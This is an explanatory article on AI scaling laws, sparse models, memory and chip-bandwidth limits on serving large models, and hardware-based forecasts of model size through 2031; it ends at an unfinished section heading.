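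When Huang and Feldman predicted 100 trillion parameters in 2021, the 2020 advice was still standard, but it does not rescue their forecasts. Starting from GPT-3, a network of that size would have called for about 6,000 times as much compute:

$$\left(\frac{100\ \text{trillion}}{175\ \text{billion}}\right)^{1/0.73} \approx 6{,}000$$

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 67 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Under the 2020 rule, the best network size for that much compute is 3.8 trillion parameters, so forecasts of 100 trillion were about 26 times too high even by the rule most favourable to large networks. If parameters and training text must grow in proportion, a network with 100 trillion parameters would need roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 60,000 times as much as GPT-4.

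### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value just as the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every length of training, so their shorter runs stopped while the rate was still too high. This made training on less text look worse than it is.

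Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause in how the 2020 study counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their counts because this made the curves cleaner. The omission matters mainly for small models. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings make up about 80% of all parameters in a model with a million other parameters, half in one with 10 million and under 5% in one with a billion.

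As models grow through this range, their non-embedding parameters, the only ones the 2020 study counted, increase much faster than their total parameters. This makes the best model size seem to rise steeply with compute. Pearce and Song simulated training runs with the Chinchilla formula, leaving out the embeddings and keeping to the model sizes in the 2020 study. They found that the best size rose as compute to the power of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 2020 study's exponent of 0.73.

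They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Switching from the 2020 learning-rate method to DeepMind's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, when it should have fallen if DeepMind's explanation were right. Models this small are weak evidence about learning rates in large ones, though. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling research, describes another replication that traced the gap to several causes, including the learning rate and how parameters were counted. Either way, the steep 2020 exponent came from how the researchers ran and measured their experiments, so it is no reason to expect much larger networks to be the best use of new compute.

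### What GPT-3 would have gained from more parameters

The formula that DeepMind fitted to all its runs has one term for parameters and one for text:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

At GPT-3's values, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives

$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 \approx 2.00$$

Giving GPT-3 ten times as many parameters would divide the 0.061 by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and lower the loss by 0.03. Training it on ten times as much text would divide the 0.251 by about 1.9 and lower the loss by 0.12. Either change would multiply the training compute by ten, but more text would lower the loss about four times as much.

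However, the numbers in this formula are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published graph, using each point's position to get its size and compute, and its colour to get its loss. The formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale needs about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

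The reported precision was also suspicious. DeepMind put the exponent for the best size between 0.454 and 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. One of the original study's lead authors then confirmed that the fitting program had caused the problem by averaging the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the errors so small that the program stopped before finding the best values. The published paper also rounded the exponent for text from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit even worse.

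The corrected formula is

$$L(N, D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

It gives an exponent of 0.51 for the best size and about 20 tokens per parameter, so the correction brought DeepMind's three methods into agreement. It also reduces the advantage of text over parameters:

| Change to GPT-3 | Fall in loss, original formula | Fall in loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
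| Ten times the parameters | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Ten times the text | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| Unlimited parameters, same text | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Unlimited text, same parameters | 0.251 | 0.132 |

The third row is the most relevant to predictions of enormous networks. Even with perfect hardware, making GPT-3 larger without also training it on more text would have lowered its loss by at most about 0.06.

Choosing the wrong size had only a small effect on loss, though. Under the corrected formula, the best model for GPT-3's compute would have had about 53 billion parameters and been trained on a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times that size, and its loss was 0.016 higher than the best possible with the same compute. A model with the right balance of parameters and training data could have matched it with about 60% of the compute.

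Differences this small are hard to interpret. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, though it did worse on four of the 57 subjects. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth progress in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. We therefore can't tell from a scaling law for loss whether a drop of 0.03 is worth the money.

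### Sparse models

A sparse model can grow in total size without doing more arithmetic per token. In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied how sparse a model should be. They define sparsity as the share of experts that a model leaves idle on each token. They trained models with sparsities from 0 to 98% on five compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP.

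Sparser models had lower loss at every budget. As sparsity rose, the best total number of parameters went up and the best number of active parameters went down. The compute formula explains why this increases the need for text. For a sparse model, with Nₐ active parameters,

$$D = \frac{C}{6N_a}$$

so a developer who halves the active parameters and keeps the compute the same must train on twice as many tokens. Chinchilla's compute paid for 1.4 trillion tokens with 70 billion active parameters. With 17.5 billion active, it would pay for 5.6 trillion. Kimi K2 has about 480 training tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

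This is how total parameter counts could reach the trillions while the arithmetic per token fell. It works only if the total can grow. When Abnar and colleagues held the total fixed, too much sparsity made the loss worse, and for models with up to about 500 million parameters, no sparsity was usually best. They also counted only arithmetic, but a sparser model needs more memory and more communication between chips, which could cancel part of the saving.

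Loss also overstates how well sparse models do on some tasks. Among models with the same loss, denser ones did better at reading comprehension, though sparsity made little difference in tests of general knowledge and language understanding. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the extra arithmetic per token helps a model work through a passage. In their experiments, writing out intermediate steps helped sparse models more than dense ones, which fits that explanation.

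Earlier research had been less encouraging. A 2022 study found that the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew, but it had trained every model on the same amount of text. When other researchers trained larger models on more text, sparse models kept their advantage. Chinchilla had shown much the same for dense models two years earlier.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) repeats the experiment with new models and a different definition of sparsity. At all five of its compute budgets, greater sparsity again raised the best total size, lowered the best active size and reduced the loss. Developers have since gone far beyond the sizes and budgets in the Apple experiments. Kimi K3 leaves 880 of its 896 experts idle, a sparsity of just over 98%, and training Kimi K2 took about 3,000 times the largest Apple budget. The Kimi models' good results suggest that the pattern continues,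 although we can't tell how well a denser model would have done with the same compute.

### Reading the same text again

If a network has to grow together with its training text, a shortage of text limits its useful size. Developers can go through the same text more than once, and experiments have measured how much that helps. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, set out a formula for it that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had published the year before:

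$$D' = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-R/15.4}\right)\right]$$

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first reading, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant 15.4 comes from experiments on text.

| Times the model reads the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 7.8 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
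| No limit | 16.4 times |

Reading the same text four times is nearly as good as having four times as much text, but the last 30 of 40 readings add only about as much as seven new texts of the same length. A developer with 100 times Kimi K2's compute would want ten times its text. By this formula, reading K2's text between 14 and 15 times would have the same effect. Repetition could therefore stretch the supply of text by a factor of about ten, which weakens Sutskever's argument that pretraining must end because there is only one internet. He could still be right, because there is a limit to how much repetition helps and the experiments used much smaller models than K2.

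Muennighoff's group found that surplus parameters, meaning those beyond the best number for the available text, lose their value faster than repeated text. They modeled both with the same formula, using a constant of 5.31 for surplus parameters and 15.4 for repeated text. By this formula, a network ten times the best size for its text performs like one 5.3 times that size. A network 1,000 times the best size performs like one 6.3 times that size, and making it larger doesn't help.

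The exact ceiling of 6.3 deserves some scepticism, because it partly results from the researchers' choice of an exponential formula, which always levels off. The comparison between the two constants is more useful. It implies that a developer who has run out of text should use extra compute mainly for more readings and less for a larger network.

### Smaller models that are cheaper to run

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that the ratio is optimal only in this sense, because it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards.

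Chinchilla can illustrate why a company with many customers may prefer a smaller model trained on more text. By the corrected formula, a model half its size would reach the same loss if it trained on 3.65 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. The training would take 30% more compute:

$$6 \times 3.5 \times 10^{10} \times 3.65 \times 10^{12} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

compared with 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. But running a model takes 2N operations per token, so the smaller one saves 7 × 10¹⁰ operations on every token it reads or writes. The extra training pays for itself after

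$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{23}}{7 \times 10^{10}} \approx 2.5\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

A popular chatbot can process that many tokens quickly, which helps explain why leading models shrank after GPT-4. The Chinchilla formula is therefore a poor guide to the sizes companies will choose, because the best size for a widely used model is smaller than the formula recommends.

More training text can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. A quarter-size Chinchilla, with 17.5 billion parameters, would need over 20 trillion tokens to match the original's loss, and one with a tenth of the parameters could not match it with any amount of text. So companies still have a reason to build larger networks when they want a lower loss than a small one can reach.

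### How far to trust the curves

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that small choices in the analysis could change the conclusions. Of the 45 papers that fitted a power law, most left out details needed to repeat the work. Only 19 of the 51 included their analysis code, and just 13 included models with more than 2 billion parameters. They found no agreement on how far a curve can safely be extended beyond the data.

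The accuracy of a scaling formula depends on the choice of experiments as well as the analysis. If a researcher always uses 20 tokens per parameter, size and text rise together, and the researcher cannot tell which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests formulas fitted to such runs on models with other ratios. The Chinchilla formula accounted for 78% of the variation in loss on average, and the 2020 formula for only 50%. This is a problem for anyone using such a formula to plan a small model trained on a lot of text, or a huge one trained on little.

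The Chinchilla formula adds together separate terms for parameters and text, so it assumes that extra text helps a small network as much as a large one. Other researchers have tried to replace it. Farseer, a 2025 project, proposed a more flexible formula and released the results of its training runs. *Skaling* (2026) uses those results to test another formula, which combines Chinchilla's exponents with an interaction between size and text like the one in the 2020 formula. In predicting models larger than those in the fit, the new formula's error was about a third of Chinchilla's. When both size and text were far outside the fitted range, the two formulas did almost equally badly, with errors several times as large as inside it. A formula that fits known runs better therefore does not necessarily predict much larger ones better.

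*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the DeepMind analysis in light of the criticisms and found that its main practical advice held up.

A bigger concern is that today's models use far more training compute than the experiments did. Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 170,000 times the largest of DeepMind's nine budgets, and nearly 900 times Chinchilla's. At the top of DeepMind's data, the best size was already growing slightly more slowly than a power law would predict. Hoffmann and colleagues said that they might therefore still be overestimating the best size for large budgets. If so, a compute-optimal network of 10 trillion parameters is even further off than their estimate implies.

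A scaling law can fail outside the range of data it was fitted to. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations would contradict each other at large enough scales. Their rule for allocating compute increased the amount of training text so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss achievable with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Models have since used hundreds of times that much compute and kept improving. Developers avoided the contradiction by adding text much faster than the 2020 rule recommended.

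### Why loss follows a power law

A good theory of scaling laws could reveal where they stop holding. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues said that without one, it was hard to know when to trust their equations. Several explanations now exist, and most start from patterns in the training data. Word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. If the skills a model must learn are distributed in the same way, it will learn the common ones early and then need ever more training for each rarer one, so its loss will also fall along a power law.

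Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned a related idea into a numerical prediction. Words far apart in a text are only weakly connected, and a model needs a lot of text to tell a weak connection from chance. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured connections is about 1/√P. If the strength of a connection falls with distance n as n to the power −β, the model can detect connections up to a distance of

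$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Seeing further back makes the next word easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls as n to the power −γ. Combining the two gives

$$L - E \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Both β and γ describe the language and can be estimated without using the scaling curve, so the formula has no free parameters. Its predictions closely matched the results for models trained on two datasets, one of simple children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles. This is an advance on fitting a curve after the fact, but the formula predicts only the effect of more text, not the effect of a larger network.

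The form of the data affects the exponent. Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 language models on recorded speech. A speech model would need about 1,400 times as much compute to get the improvement in grammar that a text model gets from ten times as much. A forecast based on text models could therefore be badly wrong for networks that learn from sound.

But power laws in the data cannot be the whole explanation. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. They built this data to contain no power laws, but the loss still followed a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The exponents were about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data, far higher than for language.

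Barkeshli and colleagues also found that leaving out the constant E, as the 2020 study did, can make an exponent look less than half its true size. They reproduced several standard results for language, including the effect of counting embeddings, with transformers of only two layers. Smooth curves in small experiments may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem about models a thousand times larger, because they may reflect how networks learn almost any sequence.

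## How memory and chip speed limit the size of a usable model

Sparsity reduces the arithmetic a model needs but not the memory. During training, the main difficulty is dividing the model among enough chips. Serving the model is harder, because people are waiting for answers and a model spread over too many machines generates text slowly.

### Memory for training

Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, only two of which hold the weight itself. Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, but rounding to 16 bits could erase the small change that a single training step makes to a weight, so engineers also keep a more precise copy of every weight. Adam, the usual learning rule, adds two running averages for each weight.

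| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient (how the loss responds to the weight), 16-bit | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A trillion parameters therefore need 16 terabytes. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the minimum is

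$$\frac{16 \times 10^{12}}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 200\ \text{chips}$$

before any working memory for intermediate results. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 45 terabytes, or 560 H100s. The same data would fill just over two racks of 72 Rubin GPUs.

These numbers are small for a leading company. In training, a developer runs out of computing power long before running out of memory. A cluster of 200,000 H100s has 16 petabytes of memory, enough to hold a network of 1,000 trillion parameters during training. But if that network were dense, training it on only one token per parameter would take 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over 4,000 times as much as the largest run anyone attributes to 2026.

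### Four ways to divide a network

Engineers can split the work by data, layer, matrix or expert, and large training runs usually combine several of these methods.

Under data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The groups must add up their gradients before every update, and for a trillion parameters each copy has 2 terabytes of gradients. The links between groups can be fairly slow, because this exchange happens once per step and can overlap with the calculations. The simplest version saves no memory, since every group stores everything.

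Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. A group passes on only its results for each token, which is very little data. The drawback is that later groups sit idle until earlier ones finish, and in training the whole batch must go forward through the network before the weights can change. Engineers split the batch into small pieces to keep every group busy.

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's chips, calls pipelining "a massive hassle" in Patel's filmed blackboard lecture *Reiner Pope*. Patel, who has invested in MatX, quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that "pipelining is not wise". One reason is that it restricts the design of the network. In some Kimi models, for example, a layer can use results from several layers back, and those earlier layers may be on another rack.

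Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. The chips must combine their partial results inside every layer, so they need the fastest links available. Pope thinks this method has become much less relevant because the experts in recent models are too small to be worth splitting.

Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. The router may send a token to any of them, so every chip needs a fast connection to every other. Chips have these connections inside a scale-up system, a group of chips joined by links fast enough for them to work almost as one. In NVIDIA's Blackwell racks, switches connect each of the 72 GPUs to all the others. Links that leave the rack are typically about an eighth as fast. If a layer's experts were spread evenly over two racks, about half the traffic would use the slower links. NVIDIA describes the same problem on its older H200 servers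 when experts are spread over more than eight chips. *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP*, an engineering diary from the AI lab Nous Research, describes poor scaling even within a single server because of the software.

Splitting by layer suits the slow links much better. Pope compares the time that traffic spends on the fast links inside a rack with the time it spends on the slow ones between racks:

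$$\frac{t_{\text{inside}}}{t_{\text{between}}} = \frac{1}{8} \times 2 \times \text{experts used per token} \times \text{layers per rack}$$

The 2 is there because each token's data must travel to the experts and back. Kimi K3 uses 16 experts, so the ratio is 4 even with a single layer on each rack. The links between racks are not the bottleneck when the ratio is above 1. It therefore makes sense to keep each layer's experts inside one rack and put different layers on different racks.

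### Reading the weights for every token

A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip's arithmetic units have too little storage to keep the weights, so the chip has to read them from high-bandwidth memory again for every token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A Rubin GPU would take 2.7 milliseconds to read them. Even if the whole model fitted on one chip, a user could get at most about 370 tokens per second.

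The chip would spend nearly all that time waiting for data. Companies avoid this by batching, or processing many users' requests together and reading each weight once for all of them. In a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips read almost all 2.8 trillion parameters. A Rubin rack can do that in about a millisecond. In that time, at the 4-bit speed NVIDIA gives for training, it could do the arithmetic for about 12,000 tokens.

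For a batch smaller than that, memory speed is the limit, and adding users costs almost nothing. Beyond it, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users lengthens the wait without making tokens any cheaper. Pope's rule of thumb for the crossover is

$$\text{batch size} \approx 300 \times \frac{\text{total parameters}}{\text{active parameters}}$$

The 300 is the ratio of a chip's arithmetic speed to its memory speed. Pope says it has stayed fairly stable over several generations, though it is around 450 for Rubin, based on published figures. He says companies typically run batches two or three times larger than the formula gives, because real systems fall short of their ratings. He also says that serving users without batching could cost a thousand times as much per token.

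The rule depends only on how sparse the model is, not on its size. A company with enough customers can therefore add idle experts at little extra cost per token, if it has room to store them. It can do this with far less traffic than Google has. In Pope's example, a batch of 2,000 users produces about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of what he remembers Google announcing for Gemini.

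Batching does not reduce the time needed to read each user's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process them again. Each user has a separate cache, and it grows with the length of the conversation. When conversations are long enough, reading the caches takes longer than the arithmetic, however large the batch is.

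A prompt's tokens, unlike an answer's, are all known in advance, so the chip can process them together and use each weight many times. AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026) explains that this is why reading a prompt is limited by arithmetic and writing an answer by memory speed. It also describes NVIDIA's Groq 3, a chip with 150 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth but room for only 500 megabytes, so holding Kimi K3 at 4 bits would take 2,800 of them.

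### Why several racks answer more slowly

The 72 chips in a rack can all read their share of a layer's weights at the same time. When a model's layers are spread over several racks, each token has to go through the racks one after another, so extra racks add memory but do not make reading the weights faster. Each move between racks also adds a delay, which Pope guesses is a few milliseconds, give or take a factor of ten. With four racks, a step of 20 milliseconds might become 30.

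Adding racks also doesn't give each conversation's key-value cache more memory. Four racks have four times the memory of one, but they need four batches in progress to stay busy, so they must store four times as many conversations.

Patel suggested in the lecture that models had barely grown since GPT-4 because nobody had racks with enough memory. Pope disagreed, saying that splitting a model by layer can solve the capacity problem. He thought NVIDIA's move from 8-chip servers to 72-chip racks mattered because many more chips could read weights at once. Epoch AI had earlier found that the speed at which dense models generate text falls roughly with the square root of their size, so a model 100 times larger would be about a tenth as fast.

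In NVIDIA's own tests, its newer hardware had a much larger advantage when the model was too big for the older server's memory. On a coding workload, a rack of GB300 chips produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an 8-chip H200 server when running DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3. At 4 bits per parameter, V4-Pro takes up 0.8 terabytes and fits in the H200 server's 1.1 terabytes of memory, while K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes and does not. These are a seller's best-case figures, but the research firm SemiAnalysis also found a gap of up to 55 times between GB200 racks and older H100s, at 75 tokens per second for each user.

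### A ceiling for each generation of hardware

The independent analyst who estimated the largest training runs of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP has also calculated how large a model each generation of NVIDIA hardware can serve at a reasonable speed, which the analyst sets at 80 tokens per second for each user. The analyst assumes that predicting several tokens ahead and checking them together triples the model's speed, so each pass through all the layers can take up to 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

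A GB200 chip takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory. The analyst gives half the memory to weights and half to key-value caches. With N racks in a row, a token waits 12 milliseconds at each rack for the weights. It also waits for its own batch's caches, which add up to another 12 milliseconds over the whole row. So

$$12N + 12 \le 37.5, \qquad N \le 2.1$$

and the model can occupy two racks. Each has 14 terabytes of memory, and each weight takes half a byte:

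$$\frac{2 \times 14 \times 10^{12} \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = 28\ \text{trillion parameters}$$

The two halves cancel, so the maximum number of parameters equals the number of bytes of memory listed in the row. The years in the table are when the analyst expected companies to have enough of each system, usually a year after its release.

| Scale-up system | Year | Memory | Time to read it | Systems in a row | Ceiling (parameters) |
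|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 28 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack | 2028 | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |
| Feynman, eight linked racks | 2029 | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3 | 1,700 trillion |

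More memory does not always allow a larger usable model. GB300 has 50% more memory than GB200 but reads it no faster, so using a second rack would make answers too slow. Rubin has the same amount of memory as GB300, but its largest usable model is four times larger, entirely because its memory is faster.

The ceilings also depend heavily on the chosen speed. At 40 tokens per second, a model could occupy five GB200 racks and have 69 trillion parameters. Erdil's estimate of 100 trillion parameters for the chips of 2024 does not contradict the table, because it allowed much slower answers. Without the assumed tripling of speed from guessing ahead, even a model filling one GB200 rack would miss the target of 80 tokens per second.

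### From ceilings to forecasts

To forecast actual model sizes, the analyst compares each ceiling with the largest model that a company could afford to train well. For 2026, a calculation much like the one for Claude Mythos gives about 1.3 trillion active parameters. With eight total parameters for each active one, the model would have about 10 trillion in total.

The forecast for 2028 starts from 3 gigawatts of chips, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By then the racks should have room for a sparser model, with 30 total parameters for each active one. The analyst estimates that the best amount of training text for this design is 240 tokens per active parameter, which gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens. But the analyst assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist, and splits this 4.5-fold shortage evenly between repeating the text 2.1 times and making the model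 2.1 times larger. The larger model has 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Size the compute supports | Hardware ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 trillion | 20 to 28 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
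| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1,400 trillion | at least 1,700 trillion |

By these figures, memory limited model size in 2024, when the leading models shrank, and training compute has been the tighter limit since 2025. The account of 2024 is plausible and adds a hardware reason to the commercial ones Erdil gave. The forecasts are harder to accept because going from 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters in two years requires nearly fivefold growth a year. If Kimi's models kept growing 2.8-fold a year, they would have about 22 trillion parameters in 2028. The starting point is also uncertain, since no one outside the companies can check it.

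The forecast also depends on many separate assumptions. Companies must serve their models with 4-bit weights, because 8-bit weights would halve every ceiling. Their training runs must be as long and as efficient as the analyst assumed for 2026. The calculation ignores delays from networks and arithmetic, so real systems would be slower than 80 tokens per second. It also assumes that all the experts in a layer are inside one scale-up system.

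One reader of the forecast suggested that spreading experts over many systems, as DeepSeek has done, would raise the ceilings. The analyst replied that the ceilings were soft, and that it was unclear whether very large models could be spread out this way without becoming slow or expensive. The analyst's main claim was that companies would have little reason to stay far below the ceilings, because most of the cost of running a model comes from its active parameters and its caches.

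Another reader argued that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, as the Farseer project's formula implies. If so, the model should have fewer active parameters than forecast. The analyst expected the ratio to stay roughly stable and preferred to use measured ratios directly. The reader then plotted the Chinchilla formula's errors on Farseer's data and found a clear pattern, which suggests that the formula is missing something. The objection seems serious because the forecast for 2028 applies the ratio to about 15 times more compute than any known run has used.

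The same reader pointed out that nobody outside the labs knows how much text the labs have. With more text, they would have less need to make up for a shortage by enlarging the model. If text were unlimited, the forecast for 2028 would fall from 240 trillion parameters to about 110 trillion.

The size of the jump also surprised a reader. The analyst answered that training compute would grow only 15-fold, and that the price need not rise in proportion to total size. The 2028 model would have six times as many active parameters, but it would run on chips whose arithmetic costs a little over half as much. If the 2026 model costs $10 per million input tokens, the 2028 model might cost $33.

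### Rubin Ultra's changing schedule

The ceiling of 442 trillion depends on a rack called Kyber, which NVIDIA designed for its Rubin Ultra chips. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputers, recorded that release was planned for the second half of 2027. Each GPU would combine four pieces of silicon with 16 stacks of memory totaling about a terabyte. NVIDIA used to count each piece of silicon as a GPU, so it once described Kyber as connecting 576 GPUs but now says 144.

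In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA's Kyber rack had been delayed to 2028. According to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, the cause was a large, hard-to-manufacture circuit board in the middle of the rack. A bigger system, which would link eight racks with optical connections, was also likely to arrive late or in small numbers. NVIDIA had cancelled its fallback, two current racks joined together, after cloud companies objected to the design.

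NVIDIA replied that "our roadmap is intact", but *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that the company could have meant a roadmap it had already revised. Suppliers in Taiwan said the problem was unlikely to change NVIDIA's chip plans (Tu, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*, 2026). In November, Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, again called the roadmap "on track" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

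The chip itself also seems to have changed. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* says that NVIDIA scrapped the more powerful version of Rubin Ultra, and Wccftech describes a replacement with two pieces of silicon and eight stacks of memory. It expects NVIDIA to keep the promised performance by putting four GPUs on each board. But the Kyber rack that NVIDIA showed in 2026 had 36 boards with four GPU sockets each, according to Lockwood, which is the same 144 as before. With half the memory on each GPU, a rack would have 55 terabytes, and the ceiling for four racks would be

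$$4 \times 55\ \text{terabytes} \rightarrow \text{about 220 trillion parameters}$$

That is slightly less than the 240 trillion forecast for 2028. If Kyber does not ship until 2028, the analyst's usual one-year allowance would also move this ceiling to 2029. Companies using NVIDIA hardware would then have to plan their 2028 models for ordinary Rubin racks, which have a ceiling of 83 trillion. That is about a third of the forecast, but still 30 times the size of Kimi K3.

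Ordinary Rubin racks are arriving on time. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that they are running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and that the first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in one quarter.

### Google's larger systems

Google had very large scale-up systems years before NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. Its Ironwood TPU has 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, and a pod links up to 9,216 chips, for a total of about 1.8 petabytes. If half of that memory holds weights at half a byte each, as the analyst assumes, a single pod would hold 1,800 trillion parameters. Memory capacity is therefore not a practical limit on model size for a company with a few of these pods.

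But the links are less flexible than NVIDIA's. Each TPU connects directly to only a few neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. This suits traffic between neighbours better than the traffic of a sparse model, in which any chip may need to send data to any other. A developer could shorten the distances by keeping each layer's experts in one part of the pod, but then fewer chips would share the work of reading each layer's weights.

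When asked whether large pods explained Gemini's success in pretraining, Pope said he could not separate their effect from that of better model designs and data. But the difference may matter more if Kyber is late. TPUs are no longer only for Google's own models. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes them with Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter.

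### Measuring chips by the work they can serve

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how well a chip serves a large model. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the test workload as an AI agent that has 262,000 tokens of earlier material in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. The score accounts for memory size and speed, the links between chips, and low-precision arithmetic.

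On this index, a GB300 counts as eight H200s, although it has only about twice the memory, 1.7 times the memory speed and 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed. Much of the remaining advantage presumably comes from its ability to work with 71 other chips in the same rack. In mid-2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips made up half the world's peak AI computing power but 73% of its capacity for this kind of work. Google's newest TPUs made up about 14% of that capacity.

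Epoch AI calculated that the total serving capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. Counting operations alone would have missed much of this improvement. When Epoch AI checked its calculation against Kimi K3 running on GB300 chips, the real output was about half the predicted figure.

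Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because the move from H200 to GB300 was unusually large. It expects about 2.2-fold growth per chip from GB300 to Rubin. The analyst's ceiling for the same step rises fourfold, from 20 trillion to 83 trillion parameters, because faster memory lets a model spread over more racks before its answers become too slow. A company running a model that large would need four racks for each copy instead of one.

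## How much of the growth came from better chips, and how long it can last

Faster chips explain about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018. Most of the rest came from buying more chips and running them longer. How long the growth can last therefore depends at least as much on money, electricity and factory output as on chip design.

### Chip speed, chip numbers and training time

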